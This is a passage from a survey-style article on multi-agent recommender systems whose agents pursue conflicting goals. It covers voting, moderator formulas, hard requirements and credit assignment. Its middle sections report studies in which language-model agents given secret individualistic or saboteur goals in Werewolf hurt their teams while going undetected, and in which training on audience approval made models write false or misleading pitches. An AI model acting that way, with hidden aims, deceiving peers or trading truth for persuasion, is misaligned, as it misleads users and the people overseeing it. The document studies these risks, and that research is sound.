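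Aird and colleagues assume that one organisation builds all the agents and that they are "on the same team", so they add no protection against inflated targets or collusion. This assumption is reasonable for Kiva, but would be harder to defend in a marketplace where sellers helped to define the agents that represent them, since sellers would have the same motive to exaggerate as advertisers in an auction. Aird and colleagues also concede that SCRUF-D has no built-in definition of fairness and would combine a harmful agent's preferences in the same way as any other agent's.

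SCRUF-D has no main objective, G, separate from the vote. If Kiva took accuracy as its main objective, the African loan that displaced a better-matched one would be a clear cross-purpose change. But Kiva's mission includes financial inclusion, so the organisation may want that displacement. The recommender's weight in the vote reflects that judgement, but testing on old ratings cannot show whether the weight is right.

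The agents count how often a loan appears, not whether anyone funds it. If a lender ignores the African loan, the borrower gains nothing and the lender has lost a better match. Also counting funded loans might help, because it would give Kiva an outcome to compare across weights. Aird and colleagues mention learning the link between exposure and benefit as future work.

All these tests used two agents with the same kind of fairness measure. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness* (Aird, Štefancová and colleagues, 2024) later combined agents with different definitions of fairness on several datasets. This flexibility makes the system harder to adopt. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left SCRUF-D out of its comparisons because each fairness concern would have needed its own utility function, designed and calibrated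 separately for each of four datasets.

### Three language models propose cities

SCRUF-D's agents follow short formulas. Banerjee, Satish and colleagues (2025), in *Collab-REC*, use language models instead, so that agents can work from a request in ordinary words, such as one for a walkable, uncrowded city with museums in September. Collab-REC recommends ten cities from a catalogue of 200 in Europe. It has three agents:

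- The personalisation agent follows the traveller's stated budget, dates and interests.
- The popularity agent considers how many visitors a city receives.
- The sustainability agent considers walkability, air quality and crowding in the travel season.

The moderator that combines their proposals is an ordinary program with no language model in it. The agents never exchange messages, and their instructions tell them that they know of no other agents. The "negotiation" is a loop:

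1. Each agent proposes a ranked list of ten cities.
2. The moderator checks the lists against a database, scores the cities and publishes the ten best as a joint offer.
3. It tells each agent what was wrong with its list and which cities it may no longer propose.
4. Each agent submits a new list that keeps at least seven cities from the joint offer.

The three agents' instructions conflict less than their names suggest. If a traveller states no preference about crowds, the popularity agent has to favour cities with few or moderate numbers of visitors. The sustainability agent also favours less crowded places by default. Two of the three agents therefore lean away from the most popular cities, and no agent represents the revenue that a booking platform might earn from them. The prompt writers had thus settled much of the compromise before the moderator scored any city.

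### The moderator's formula

In each round, a city that agent i proposes gains

(w₁rᵢ + w₂dᵢ − w₃hᵢ) / rankᵢ,

where rankᵢ is the city's place in the agent's list. The agent's success, rᵢ, is the average share of the filters assigned to it that its ten cities satisfy. Its reliability, dᵢ, is higher the less its list has changed since the previous round. The invalid share, hᵢ, is the fraction of its cities that are outside the catalogue or already banned. The moderator adds up these gains over all agents and rounds.

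Suppose the personalisation agent has r = 0.8 and d = 0.7, the sustainability agent has r = 0.6 and d = 0.9, and neither proposes an invalid city. With all three weights at 1, both agents total 1.5, so each adds 1.5 points to its first city and 0.3 to its fifth. The personalisation agent met more of its filters and the sustainability agent changed its list less, but these differences cancel out because the weights are equal.

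The formula scores each agent's list as a whole, so a city's own fit affects the total only through the list's average. A city in fifth place gains 0.3 points whether it meets all of the traveller's filters or none. Points also accumulate, so a city that several agents propose early keeps an advantage over a better one that appears later.

Banning cities can undo that advantage. Under "aggressive" rejection, the moderator permanently bans any city in the joint offer that at least one agent leaves out of its next list, which in effect gives every agent a veto. "Majority" rejection bans a city only if two agents leave it out. Each agent may drop three cities, so aggressive rejection can ban up to nine of the ten in one round, and majority rejection up to four.

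The loop stops immediately if every city satisfies every filter. Otherwise it runs for at least three rounds and stops when the share of satisfied filters has improved by less than 0.005 over the last two rounds. It usually took about four rounds, with a maximum of ten.

### What repetition gained

The tests in the March 2026 version used 900 travel requests written by a language model, split equally among popular, moderately popular and little-visited cities. Banerjee and colleagues compared Collab-REC with a single language model that received the whole request, and with three agents whose proposals the moderator merged once. The table gives the average share of filters that the final ten cities satisfied, with aggressive rejection.

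| Language model | Single agent | Three agents, one round | Three agents, early stopping | Three agents, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.465 | 0.594 | 0.657 | 0.620 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.520 | 0.616 | 0.648 | 0.617 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.632 | 0.640 | 0.661 | 0.625 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.616 | 0.618 | 0.647 | 0.617 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.536 | 0.597 | 0.666 | 0.624 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.650 | 0.618 |

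With early stopping, Collab-REC beat the single agent for every model. Splitting the task among three agents made a significant difference by itself for only three of the six models (Claude, Gemini and Olmo). Part of Claude's large gain may reflect formatting failures when it worked as a single agent, where it gave no valid answer to about 157 of the 900 requests. If the average counts those as zeros, Claude's single-agent score on the valid answers was about 0.56.

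Most of the gain from repetition disappeared when runs continued to ten rounds, and GPT-OSS ended below its one-round score. Bans are a plausible cause, since they could remove poor cities at first and use up good ones later. Consistent with this, aggressive rejection scored higher than majority rejection for all six models when runs stopped early, but lower when they continued to ten rounds. Early stopping also keeps any perfect list it finds, whereas a ten-round run can replace it.

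Two baselines used no language model. One recommended ten random cities and satisfied 50.1% of the filters. The other recommended the ten most popular cities to every traveller and satisfied 67.6%, more than any version of Collab-REC. Popular cities may offer more of what travellers ask for, and a request to avoid crowds counts as only one filter among several.

### What each goal lost

The argument for Collab-REC must therefore rest on how it spreads visitors. Banerjee and colleagues measure this with the Gini index, which is 0 if every city in the catalogue is recommended equally often and close to 1 if a few cities get almost all the recommendations. The fixed list scored 0.95. With Claude, the single agent scored 0.71 and Collab-REC 0.65, and the share of the catalogue recommended at least once rose from 66% to 81.5%. With Gemini, the Gini index fell from 0.66 to 0.63 and the share rose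 from 64.5% to 73.5%.

Olmo's share fell from 100% to 77%, but this apparent exception probably arose because its single agent ignored the limit of ten cities and so covered the whole catalogue. That agent's figures imply about 54 recommended cities per request.

Collab-REC's share of satisfied filters was at least one percentage point lower than the fixed list's, but it recommended a much wider spread of cities. Running ten rounds instead of stopping early was a worse trade-off, because Claude's share of satisfied filters fell by 3.7 points while its Gini index improved by only 0.01. It was also slower. Gemini needed about 60 seconds for four rounds and 134 for ten, which is a long wait for a list of cities.

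The success score combines all the filters in a request, so a gain on sustainability can hide a loss on budget. Banerjee and colleagues tested the parts of the scoring formula by removing them one at a time, but they did not remove any of the agents. Without that test, we cannot tell whether the sustainability agent lowered the traveller's success, or whether the popularity agent would have produced the same spread without the sustainability agent. MMRF's test in short video left the same question open about its agents for likes and comments.

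Removing any part of the formula made little difference for Gemini. For Olmo, leaving out the agents' success lowered the share of satisfied filters from 0.65 to 0.63. Banerjee and colleagues set w₁, w₂ and w₃ to 1 to keep the formula easy to interpret and avoid tuning it on the test requests. The small effects suggest that these weights matter less than the agents' instructions and the rule for banning cities.

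In a later position paper, *Toward Agentic Reconciliation*, Banerjee, Satish and colleagues (2026) defend using a moderator without a language model. A language model could give different answers each time, invent a city, or judge proposals with its own biases, whereas a program without one gives consistent answers and cannot invent a city. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that any rule for combining the agents involves normative choices that may reflect the platform's incentives. Outsiders can inspect those choices if the rule is a fixed formula.

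Unlike SCRUF-D, Collab-REC has a quantity that could serve as G, the share of satisfied filters, because the loop stops when that share no longer improves. But the share measures how well the traveller's requests are met, so a resident of Venice benefits only if travellers request quiet cities or the agents' default instructions steer them elsewhere. An operator that wants to reduce crowding for its own sake needs a main objective that includes visitor numbers, which depend on where people actually travel.

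### Requirements instead of votes

An operator can also protect a party with a requirement that no other goal may override. *LLMs as Orchestrators* (Zhang, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach in DualAgent-Rec, a system for online shops. Each list must include enough different sellers, enough products added in the past 30 days and a reasonable balance of product categories. Within those limits, the system looks for lists that are relevant to the user, diverse and novel, where novelty means that few people have bought or reviewed the products.

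Two evolutionary optimisers share the search. Each keeps a population of candidate lists, changes and combines them at random, and retains the better ones. The *exploitation agent* ranks any list that meets the requirements above any that does not. The *exploration agent* ignores the requirements and makes larger changes, so it can find good combinations that a stricter search would miss. The two agents exchange promising lists in every generation.

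A language model coordinates the agents. At intervals, it receives a summary of their progress and decides what share of the total population each should have. It does not choose products or decide how much relevance to give up for diversity. The agents represent two ways of searching, and the requirements protect the sellers and new products.

DualAgent-Rec also relaxes the requirements at first and tightens them as the search goes on. The permitted violation in generation t is

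εₜ = ε₀ × 0.8^(t/T),

where T is the last generation. As printed, the formula ends at 0.8ε₀, so four-fifths of the initial tolerance remains. The guarantee that the final list meets every requirement must come from the last step, which selects only from lists that do, and it holds only if the search has found one.

### What hypervolume measures

Such a search produces a *Pareto front*, the set of lists that are Pareto-optimal among those it has tried. *Hypervolume* gives the whole set one score. Each list covers the region of outcomes that are no better than it on any goal, down to a fixed reference point, and the hypervolume is the size of the union of these regions.

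With two goals, the hypervolume is an area. Suppose one list has a relevance of 0.6 and a diversity of 0.2, another has 0.4 and 0.5, and the reference point is zero for both goals. The first list covers 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The second covers 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, but 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 of that overlaps with the first, so the total is 0.24. Adding a third list with 0.5 and 0.4 raises the total to 0.26, about 8% more, although the two original lists are no better. A higher hypervolume means a better range of options, but a user who receives only one list may not benefit.

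Zhang and colleagues tested DualAgent-Rec on Amazon reviews, with 100 users in each of three product categories. They report that all its lists met the requirements and that its hypervolume was 4–6% higher than that of strong baselines. Their main results also include versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | Hypervolume | Accuracy (nDCG) | Diversity | Lists that meet the requirements |
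|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualAgent-Rec | 0.156 | 0.581 | 0.247 | 100% |
| without the language model | 0.155 | 0.577 | 0.251 | 100% |
| one population instead of two | 0.152 | 0.549 | 0.238 | 100% |
| without the requirements | 0.160 | 0.562 | 0.343 | 72% |

The language model added less than 1% to the hypervolume, and the system met every requirement without it. Using two populations instead of one seems to have helped more, since the full system's hypervolume was 2.6% higher and its accuracy 5.8% higher than with a single population. These figures therefore give little support for using a language model as coordinator.

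The last row shows the results without the requirements. Hypervolume was 2.6% higher and diversity was 39% higher, but 28% of the lists broke at least one rule. Accuracy was slightly lower, so in this test protecting sellers and new products mainly reduced diversity.

In SCRUF-D, where agents vote, films by women stayed below 40% of their target even when their agent had the greatest need. A hard requirement of 12% would put at least two such films in every list of ten, if the recommender had found two. But it would do so even for users with no interest in them, and the film-makers would have no reason to expect a third. SCRUF-D can instead make up a shortfall by recommending the films to users who are more likely to enjoy them, though too few such users may arrive.

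In DualAgent-Rec, the business sets the weights indirectly, through the levels of its requirements. Above those levels, relevance, diversity and novelty still compete, and the system has no main objective for ranking acceptable compromises. The algorithm returns the "best" feasible list, but the description of the method includes no rule for comparing a more relevant list with a more diverse one. A shop would have to supply that rule before it could show customers a list.

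## Language-model agents that are given their goals in words

An operator that builds its agents from language models can write such a rule in ordinary words in a *prompt*, the instructions that a model receives before it starts work. Collab-REC's three agents got their interests this way. The prompt, which the model has to interpret, replaces the numerical reward that the agents for likes or for in-shop search learned from.

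### What a prompt leaves open

An agent that learns from rewards keeps adjusting, but a prompted agent that does badly does not change until somebody notices and edits its prompt.

Prompts also rarely specify how much of one goal to give up for another. LinkedIn's λ is an explicit weight on each unit of engagement. An instruction such as "promote new sellers, but keep the list relevant" includes no weight, so one model might give new sellers one place in ten and another might give them eight in ten.

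An agent's behavior also depends on the model's earlier training. Developers train most language models to help whoever is asking, so an agent told to represent new sellers may still rank products by what the shopper would like best. An operator could test for this by running the same model with and without those instructions and comparing the rankings.

An agent for new sellers could fail in three ways:

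- *A badly stated goal.* The prompt asks for "new sellers", and the model picks sellers with newly listed products. Established brands fill the list.
- *A stated goal not pursued.* The prompt is clear, but the model ranks by the shopper's taste, or gives up its own list when another agent objects.
- *A goal pursued too well.* New sellers fill the whole page, shoppers leave, and total sales fall.

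A cross-purpose change, in which the agent's own measure (places for new sellers) rises while G falls, occurs only when the agent pursues its goal too well. Better wording can fix a badly stated goal, but it does little for an agent that yields to others and could make an agent that already pushes too hard worse. Running the agent alone helps to distinguish these cases. If its list includes many new sellers when it works alone but few when it works in the group, the prompt is probably fine and the agent is yielding.

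The position of an instruction in a prompt can matter as much as its wording, whereas a numerical weight has the same effect anywhere in a sum. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Deldjoo on recommenders built from ChatGPT, which found that making fairness part of the model's role ("act as a fair recommender") was more effective than adding a fairness instruction to the request. Prompts that asked for fairness led to recommendations of newer items from more genres, but significantly lowered accuracy.

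### Several agents with one goal

Before blaming a poor result on conflicting goals, an operator needs to know how dividing the work affects results by itself. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo measured this with one model, the August 2025 version of gpt-5-mini. In each task, the model received a user's past Amazon purchases and ten products from one category. One was the product the user bought next, and the other nine were random. Every agent had the same goal of ranking the ten products well.

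The researchers drew 100 users at random from each of four categories, including electronics and toys. They also took the 100 users in each category whose past purchases had the least similar titles. The table gives nDCG, which in this test is 1 when the right product comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.50 when it comes third. A random order scores 0.454.

| Workflow | Model calls | Cost relative to one call | Random users | Users with varied purchases |
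|---|---|---|---|---|
| one call | 1 | 1.0 | 0.720 | 0.632 |
| profile the user, then rank | 2 | 1.5 | 0.716 | 0.637 |
| plan, profile, rank | 3 | 2.2 | 0.710 | 0.640 |
| rank, criticise, revise | 3 | 3.8 | 0.692 | 0.625 |
| debate between two rankers | 4 | 4.3 | 0.721 | 0.635 |
| plan, three rankers, arbitrator | 5 | 5.2 | 0.716 | 0.647 |
| plan, profile, three rankers, arbitrator | 6 | 5.6 | 0.720 | 0.642 |

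For randomly chosen users, no workflow clearly beat a single call, and the one with a critic did worst, scoring 3.8% lower than a single call. The critic had no information about the next purchase that the ranker lacked, so it could only offer a second opinion, and the ranker revised its list in response. For users with varied purchases, a planner, three rankers and an arbitrator together scored 2.5% higher than a single call, but took about three times as long.

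That gain may come from combining three attempts rather than from giving agents different roles. The study did not include a workflow that merged three ordinary rankings without a planner, which would separate the two explanations. It also reports no margins of error for the averages. With 400 users in each column, a difference of about 0.01 may be due to chance.

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo attribute the critic's effect to errors that spread from one agent to the next. If agent i produces a false message with probability pᵢ, they put the chance that the user receives an error at

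1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

For three agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives 14%. It assumes that errors are independent and that no agent corrects another's mistake. It therefore fits the critic better than it fits the workflow with six calls, which scored the same as a single call for random users. Adding an agent lowered quality even though all the agents had the same goal, so a fall in G after adding an agent does not prove that goals conflict.

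They discuss conflicting goals separately, without an experiment. They consider a mismatch between the agents' local incentives and the system's goal a central cause of unwanted group behaviour. For example, if content providers' agents focus on engagement, sensational items may come to dominate. Agents may also collude, for instance by promoting one another's items, even if nobody programmed them to.

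Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo suggest tracking an "objective-conflict rate", which measures how often an agent's incentive diverges from the system's objective. This rate needs to be paired with a measure of harm, because a hundred disagreements about the order of two similar films may do less harm than one disagreement that drives a user away.

### Agents that give way to one another

The critic's effect suggests that a model may revise a good answer because another agent objected. Forster and colleagues list related weaknesses in groups of language models that make decisions by discussion. *Position bias* gives more influence to the agent that speaks first. More articulate agents can also dominate the others. *Confirmation bias* leads a group to favour evidence for a view it already holds. Models also conform to one another, which can amplify a bias that several of them share.

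These biases weight the agents' goals in ways the operator did not choose. For example, if a travel site's sustainability agent always responds last, it may have less influence than the agent for popular cities, even though the operator meant them to count equally. The operator could check for this by rerunning the same requests with the response order shuffled and seeing whether the recommended cities change.

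*Fair Agents* proposes a design but reports no experiment of its own, and some of the studies it cites tested debates on other tasks, such as summarising and translating computer code. It is therefore better evidence that these biases exist than of how large they are in a recommender.

Forster and colleagues' remedy is to have each agent submit a ranked list and to combine the lists with a voting rule such as Borda or Copeland. They also hide each agent's instructions and preferences from the others to limit strategic behaviour. The order in which the lists arrive doesn't affect a Borda count, and neither does how persuasively an agent writes. But a vote on rankings also gives agents no way to share their reasons, so an agent that knows a museum is closed in September can't tell the others why they should drop the city.

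### One player with a different goal

In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a group a different goal and measured the effect on its team. The agents played the party game Werewolf, in which six of the eight players belong to the village and two are werewolves who hide among them. Each night the werewolves pick a victim, the Seer (a member of the village) secretly learns one player's role, and the Doctor protects one player. Each day the players talk and then vote on whom to expel. The village wins if it expels both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

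In each altered game, the researchers changed one player's goal but not its role. A *benevolent* player tried to win for its team, an *individualistic* player tried only to stay alive, and a *malevolent* player tried to make its own team lose. The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of role, goal and model. The table shows how often the Doctor protected itself.

| Model | Benevolent Doctor | Individualistic Doctor | Malevolent Doctor |
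|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 5.7% | 38.0% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 70.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.1% | 23.7% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.6% | 33.3% | 21.0% |

Words alone therefore worked as an incentive in all four models, but the size of the effect varied widely. An operator who replaces one model with another cannot assume that the same prompt will affect both equally.

The village won about 71% of games when everyone played for their team. One individualistic player on its side lowered this by about 14 percentage points on average. Few of the separate results were statistically significant, because over 30 games a win rate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 83%. A malevolent player significantly lowered the win rate in every village role. The largest drop, 57 points, came with a malevolent Seer, because the other players relied on information from the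 Seer that they could not check.

The individualistic players hurt their team but did not survive significantly more often. They became more secretive, but silence also looks suspicious in this game. An individualistic Seer revealed its role or its findings in 37% of its statements, compared with 53% for a benevolent one. If G is the village's win rate and the agent's own measure is survival, this was an attempted cross-purpose change that failed, because G fell and survival did not clearly rise. *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game* (2026), apparently an earlier version of the study, reports that agents with altered goals often achieved them, which may describe the malevolent players better than the individualistic ones.

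Malevolent players also usually kept trying to survive, although their new goal did not require it and their own elimination would mostly have helped the side they secretly served. Only a malevolent werewolf whose partner had already been eliminated would openly ask the others to expel it. Surviving gives a saboteur more time to do harm, so these players were not simply disobeying. Still, their behavior suggests that a new goal in a prompt may not fully replace the usual way of playing a role.

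The other players rarely noticed the altered goals. Twice a day, the researchers asked each player whether anyone was pursuing a goal that did not belong to their role, and more than 90% of the time the player said no. Public statements looked similar under all three goals, but private votes and night-time actions changed.

The individualistic player is a closer parallel to a recommender's agents than the saboteur or the hidden teams, because it resembles an agent whose only goal is to keep its own items on the page. Few operators would write a saboteur's prompt, and most recommenders have no hidden teams. The Seer's large effect probably carries over to any agent that holds information the others need and cannot check, such as the only agent with access to users' histories. The failure to detect altered goals suggests that recommender agents that supervise one another by reading messages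 could miss them too. An operator would learn more from a log of how often a provider's agent puts its own items first.

### Models trained to win an audience

Fauchard and colleagues changed the goal in the prompt without changing the models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the messages that won over an audience, but kept the instruction to be truthful in the prompts.

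They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Training worked as follows:

1. The model writes two messages from the same source text, each preceded by its reasoning.
2. Twenty simulated people, which gpt-4o-mini plays from different personal profiles, read both messages. Each chooses one and gives reasons.
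3. The model learns to imitate the message that the majority chose, together with the reasoning that led to it. In a variant called *text feedback*, it also learns to predict the audience's reasons.

Another model, gpt-4o, then checked new messages for false or misleading claims. Its verdict matched a human's on 18 of the 20 messages sampled for each task. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and original models equally.

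| Task | Model | Win rate against the original model | False or misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

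In five of the six cases, the model won more often and became less truthful. One pitch for a watch case, for example, praised its soft silicone, a material the product description did not mention. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often while writing fewer false posts.

Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. Each test used 1,024 source texts, so Llama's 14% rise in misleading pitches is from about 23 to about 27. Qwen's rise on social media, from about 17 false posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. El and Zou's abstract pairs the 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain comes from the model trained without text feedback, whose misleading pitches rose by 5.7%. The "sales" are choices between two pitches for the same product, not purchases.

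The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by age, income and similar facts, misleading pitches still rose by 18% on average and populist campaign language by 19%, but disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average.

In one check with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated audience. They chose the pitch that made them more likely to buy, so the result doesn't show whether they would have been satisfied with the product.

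The prompt told the models to be truthful, but training rewarded whatever persuaded the audience, so the models learned to win at the expense of accuracy. A similar conflict could arise on a shopping platform if a seller's agent writes product descriptions and its engineers retrain it on clicks. The agent might invent details that attract clicks but disappoint customers, much as YouTube's early focus on clicks could encourage sensational titles. An agent that works only from a prompt and never learns from its results does not face this training pressure. El and Zou's findings cover only two models of 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

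### Goals that people can edit and reasons they can read

Language models also have an advantage over agents that learn from a numerical reward, because an operator can change their behaviour without retraining them. In the Werewolf games, a change of wording made Qwen's Doctor protect itself more than six times as often. TSCAC's engineers, by contrast, have to train a new policy whenever they change the strength of its constraint. An operator can correct a badly stated goal in a prompt within minutes, but still has to test whether the new wording works.

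LinkedIn's rule is just as quick to adjust, because λ is a number in a formula, and the effect of changing it is easier to predict. Words are more useful for goals that nobody has turned into a number, such as what residents want from tourism. Forster and colleagues propose gathering such goals through interviews, surveys or joint design sessions, but caution that current methods assume people can state their values clearly as fixed instructions. They don't require every agent to be a language model, and a simple rule may be enough for an agent that only has to give each provider a fair share of places.

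A language model may also protect interests that would be lost under a formula. Forster and colleagues cite a comparison by Uchoa and colleagues in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while numerical aggregation tended to maximise overall utility. However, the comparison included only one aggregation method, and the tests of SCRUF-D showed how much the choice of voting rule matters. Mediation by a language model also carries the risks of bias and inconsistency that led Banerjee and colleagues not to use one in Collab-REC's moderator.

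Language-model agents can write out their reasons, which may reveal things they hide from other agents in their messages. Fauchard and colleagues compared the private reasoning that players wrote before speaking. For every model, this reasoning fell into distinct groups by the player's goal, except that individualistic and benevolent werewolves were hard to tell apart. Part of this separation is trivial, since a player whose goal is survival may begin by writing that survival is its sole objective.

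The agents' reasoning is more informative about their methods. One individualistic Seer knew which player was a werewolf and planned to accuse them without revealing how it knew, to avoid becoming a target. An operator could find such a plan in a log, whereas the policies of Taobao's search engines produced only ranking weights.

Written reasons are still weaker evidence than actions, because a model may choose a product for one reason and give another. Training can also change the reasons a model gives. El and Zou's models learned to imitate the reasoning behind winning messages, so the audience's choices influenced the models' private reasoning as well as their public messages. An operator that trains an agent on its results should check the agent's stated reasons against its record of choices.

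## Measuring and rewarding what each agent adds to the whole

A record of an agent's choices is more useful if the operator can tell how those choices affected the main objective, G. Working this out is called *credit assignment*. It is hard because all the agents influence G at once, so a rise in watch time after the likes agent changes its policy may be due to the comments agent. The usual approach is to estimate what G would have been if one agent had acted differently while the others acted the same.

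### The difference reward

Choose a default action cᵢ for agent i, such as leaving its place on the page empty. The agent's *difference reward* is G with its actual action minus G with the default:

Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Now let the agent switch from aᵢ to aᵢ′ while the others stay as they are. The last term does not depend on the agent's action, so it cancels:

Dᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = [G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − [G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]
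= G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The agent therefore raises its reward exactly when it raises G, and a cross-purpose change is impossible.

In the phone and case example, module A shows a phone. Module B's difference reward is 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 clicks for showing a second phone and 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 clicks for showing a case, so it now chooses the case. The VCG auction gives advertisers the same incentive, because an advertiser's value minus its payment equals what its presence adds to the total value.

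The default affects the size of the reward but not the agent's choice. If module B's default were a phone instead of an empty place, the reward would be 0 for the phone and 0.10 for the case, the same difference as before. But an operator deciding whether to keep module B at all needs to compare its recommendation with an empty place.

The proof also assumes that the other agents' choices stay fixed. Suppose both modules show phones and each learns that a case would earn 0.10 more. If both switch at once and two cases draw only 0.20 clicks, the page's clicks drop from 0.35 to 0.20. The operator can avoid this by letting the modules learn in turn. Tumer and Wolpert started their agents' learning a few at a time for a similar reason in the experiments in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*.

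With difference rewards, the arrangement that maximises G is always an equilibrium. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) concludes that agents with rewards of this kind cannot produce a tragedy of the commons. They can still settle on an arrangement that no agent can improve by switching alone, even if a better one exists. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and G is 2 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B and 1 if they differ. If both start with A, switching alone would lower G to 1, so neither agent switches and G stays at 2.

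### A reward that an agent can learn from

Rewarding every agent with G itself would also rule out cross-purpose changes, and it needs no default action. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) explain in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* why this often works badly. They set two requirements for an agent's private reward. The system must be *factored*, meaning that an agent's change raises its reward exactly when it raises G. The reward must also have high *learnability*, meaning that it responds strongly to the agent's own actions and weakly to other agents' actions.

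Suppose a platform has 100 modules that do not affect one another. Each module's clicks vary by about 10 from day to day, and a better choice by one module would add 5 clicks a day. The random variations partly cancel, so the total varies by about 100. A module rewarded with the total must detect an effect of 5 in noise of 100. Its difference reward removes the other 99 modules' clicks, which leaves noise of 10. The number of days needed to detect the effect grows with the square of the noise, so learning from the total takes about 100 times as long.

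Wolpert and colleagues tested three rewards in a simulation. Each week, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors added y × e^(−y/6) to G. This amount is highest with six visitors, because people enjoy neither an empty bar nor a full one. Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for each night and favoured nights with high estimates. The table shows the average weekly value of G after 2,000 weeks.

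| Reward paid to each agent | Factored | Value of G |
|---|---|---|
| an equal share of its night's contribution to G | no | 3.25 |
| G | yes | 6.01 |
| the difference reward | yes | 13.05 |

Agents given the difference reward came close to the maximum of about 13.2. Agents given G as their reward eventually did as well, but needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. Agents given equal shares got worse over time, even though the shares add up exactly to G.

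The reason is the same as for the second phone. If a seventh visitor joins six others on one night, her share is 0.31, much more than she would get on an overcrowded night. But the night's contribution falls from 2.21 to 2.18, so her difference reward is −0.03. Dividing G among the agents, as a page's clicks are divided among its modules, does not make the system factored.

The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. This is harmless for simulated agents whose only job is to maximise G. If the agents represented people or sellers, G would also need to count how badly the 132 fared, because a difference reward doesn't account for interests that G omits.

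In a second test by Tumer and Wolpert, between 100 and 1,000 agents each decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a group. G depended on how nearly the errors of the chosen devices cancelled out. Agents rewarded with G had difficulty learning. The best results came from a difference reward that compared an agent's action with its average action instead of a fixed default. With 1,000 agents, this reward produced an error up to twenty times smaller than that of a simple search. The version with a fixed default did less well as the number of agents grew, so the default can affect how quickly an agent learns even though it does not affect which action is best.

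### COMA's counterfactual baseline

A live recommender can rarely calculate a difference reward directly, because nobody observes what the user would have done on the other page. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, estimate the missing value with a shared critic. Their method, COMA, compares the critic's estimate for the agents' actual actions with an average over what one agent might have done:

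Aᵢ = Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ πᵢ(b | s) Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ), summed over agent i's possible actions b.

The average is called a *counterfactual baseline*. It replaces the default action, so the designer does not have to choose one. Suppose module A shows a phone, and module B shows a phone with probability 0.6 and a case with probability 0.4. With a perfect critic, the baseline is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.39. B gets −0.04 for showing the phone and +0.06 for showing the case, so training makes B more likely to show the case.

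Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and every agent received the same team reward. The table gives the percentage of battles won, with 95% confidence margins.

| Team | Separate critics | Shared critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 ± 6 | 83 ± 5 | 87 ± 3 |
| 5 marines | 63 ± 2 | 71 ± 9 | 81 ± 5 |
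| 5 wraiths | 57 ± 5 | 76 ± 1 | 82 ± 3 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 ± 9 | 39 ± 5 | 47 ± 5 |

The last two columns differ only in the baseline, whereas the Taobao test of a shared critic had no comparison that changed only one component. COMA won more often with all four teams, although the error margins overlap for three of them. For three of the four teams, the shared critic accounts for more of the improvement over separate critics than the counterfactual baseline does.

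In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) prove that subtracting such a baseline only reduces the noise in training updates, leaving the average update the same as if every agent were rewarded with G. The method therefore improves learnability but does not let agents escape an arrangement that no single agent can improve. They also find that COMA's critic is hard to train with many agents, because its targets keep changing as the agents learn. They suggest learning the immediate reward instead, which is an ordinary prediction task with fixed targets.

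### QMIX and the condition for separate choices

Another approach is to split an estimate of G into a value for each agent. In the simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), the estimate is the sum of the agents' values. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes a more flexible version, QMIX. Each agent i has a network that gives a value Qᵢ to each of its actions, and a mixing network combines the agents' values into an estimate for the whole team, Q_tot. After training, the operator can discard the mixing network, and each agent picks the action with its highest Qᵢ.

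For this to work, the agents' separate choices must add up to the best joint choice. QMIX ensures this with the condition

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i,

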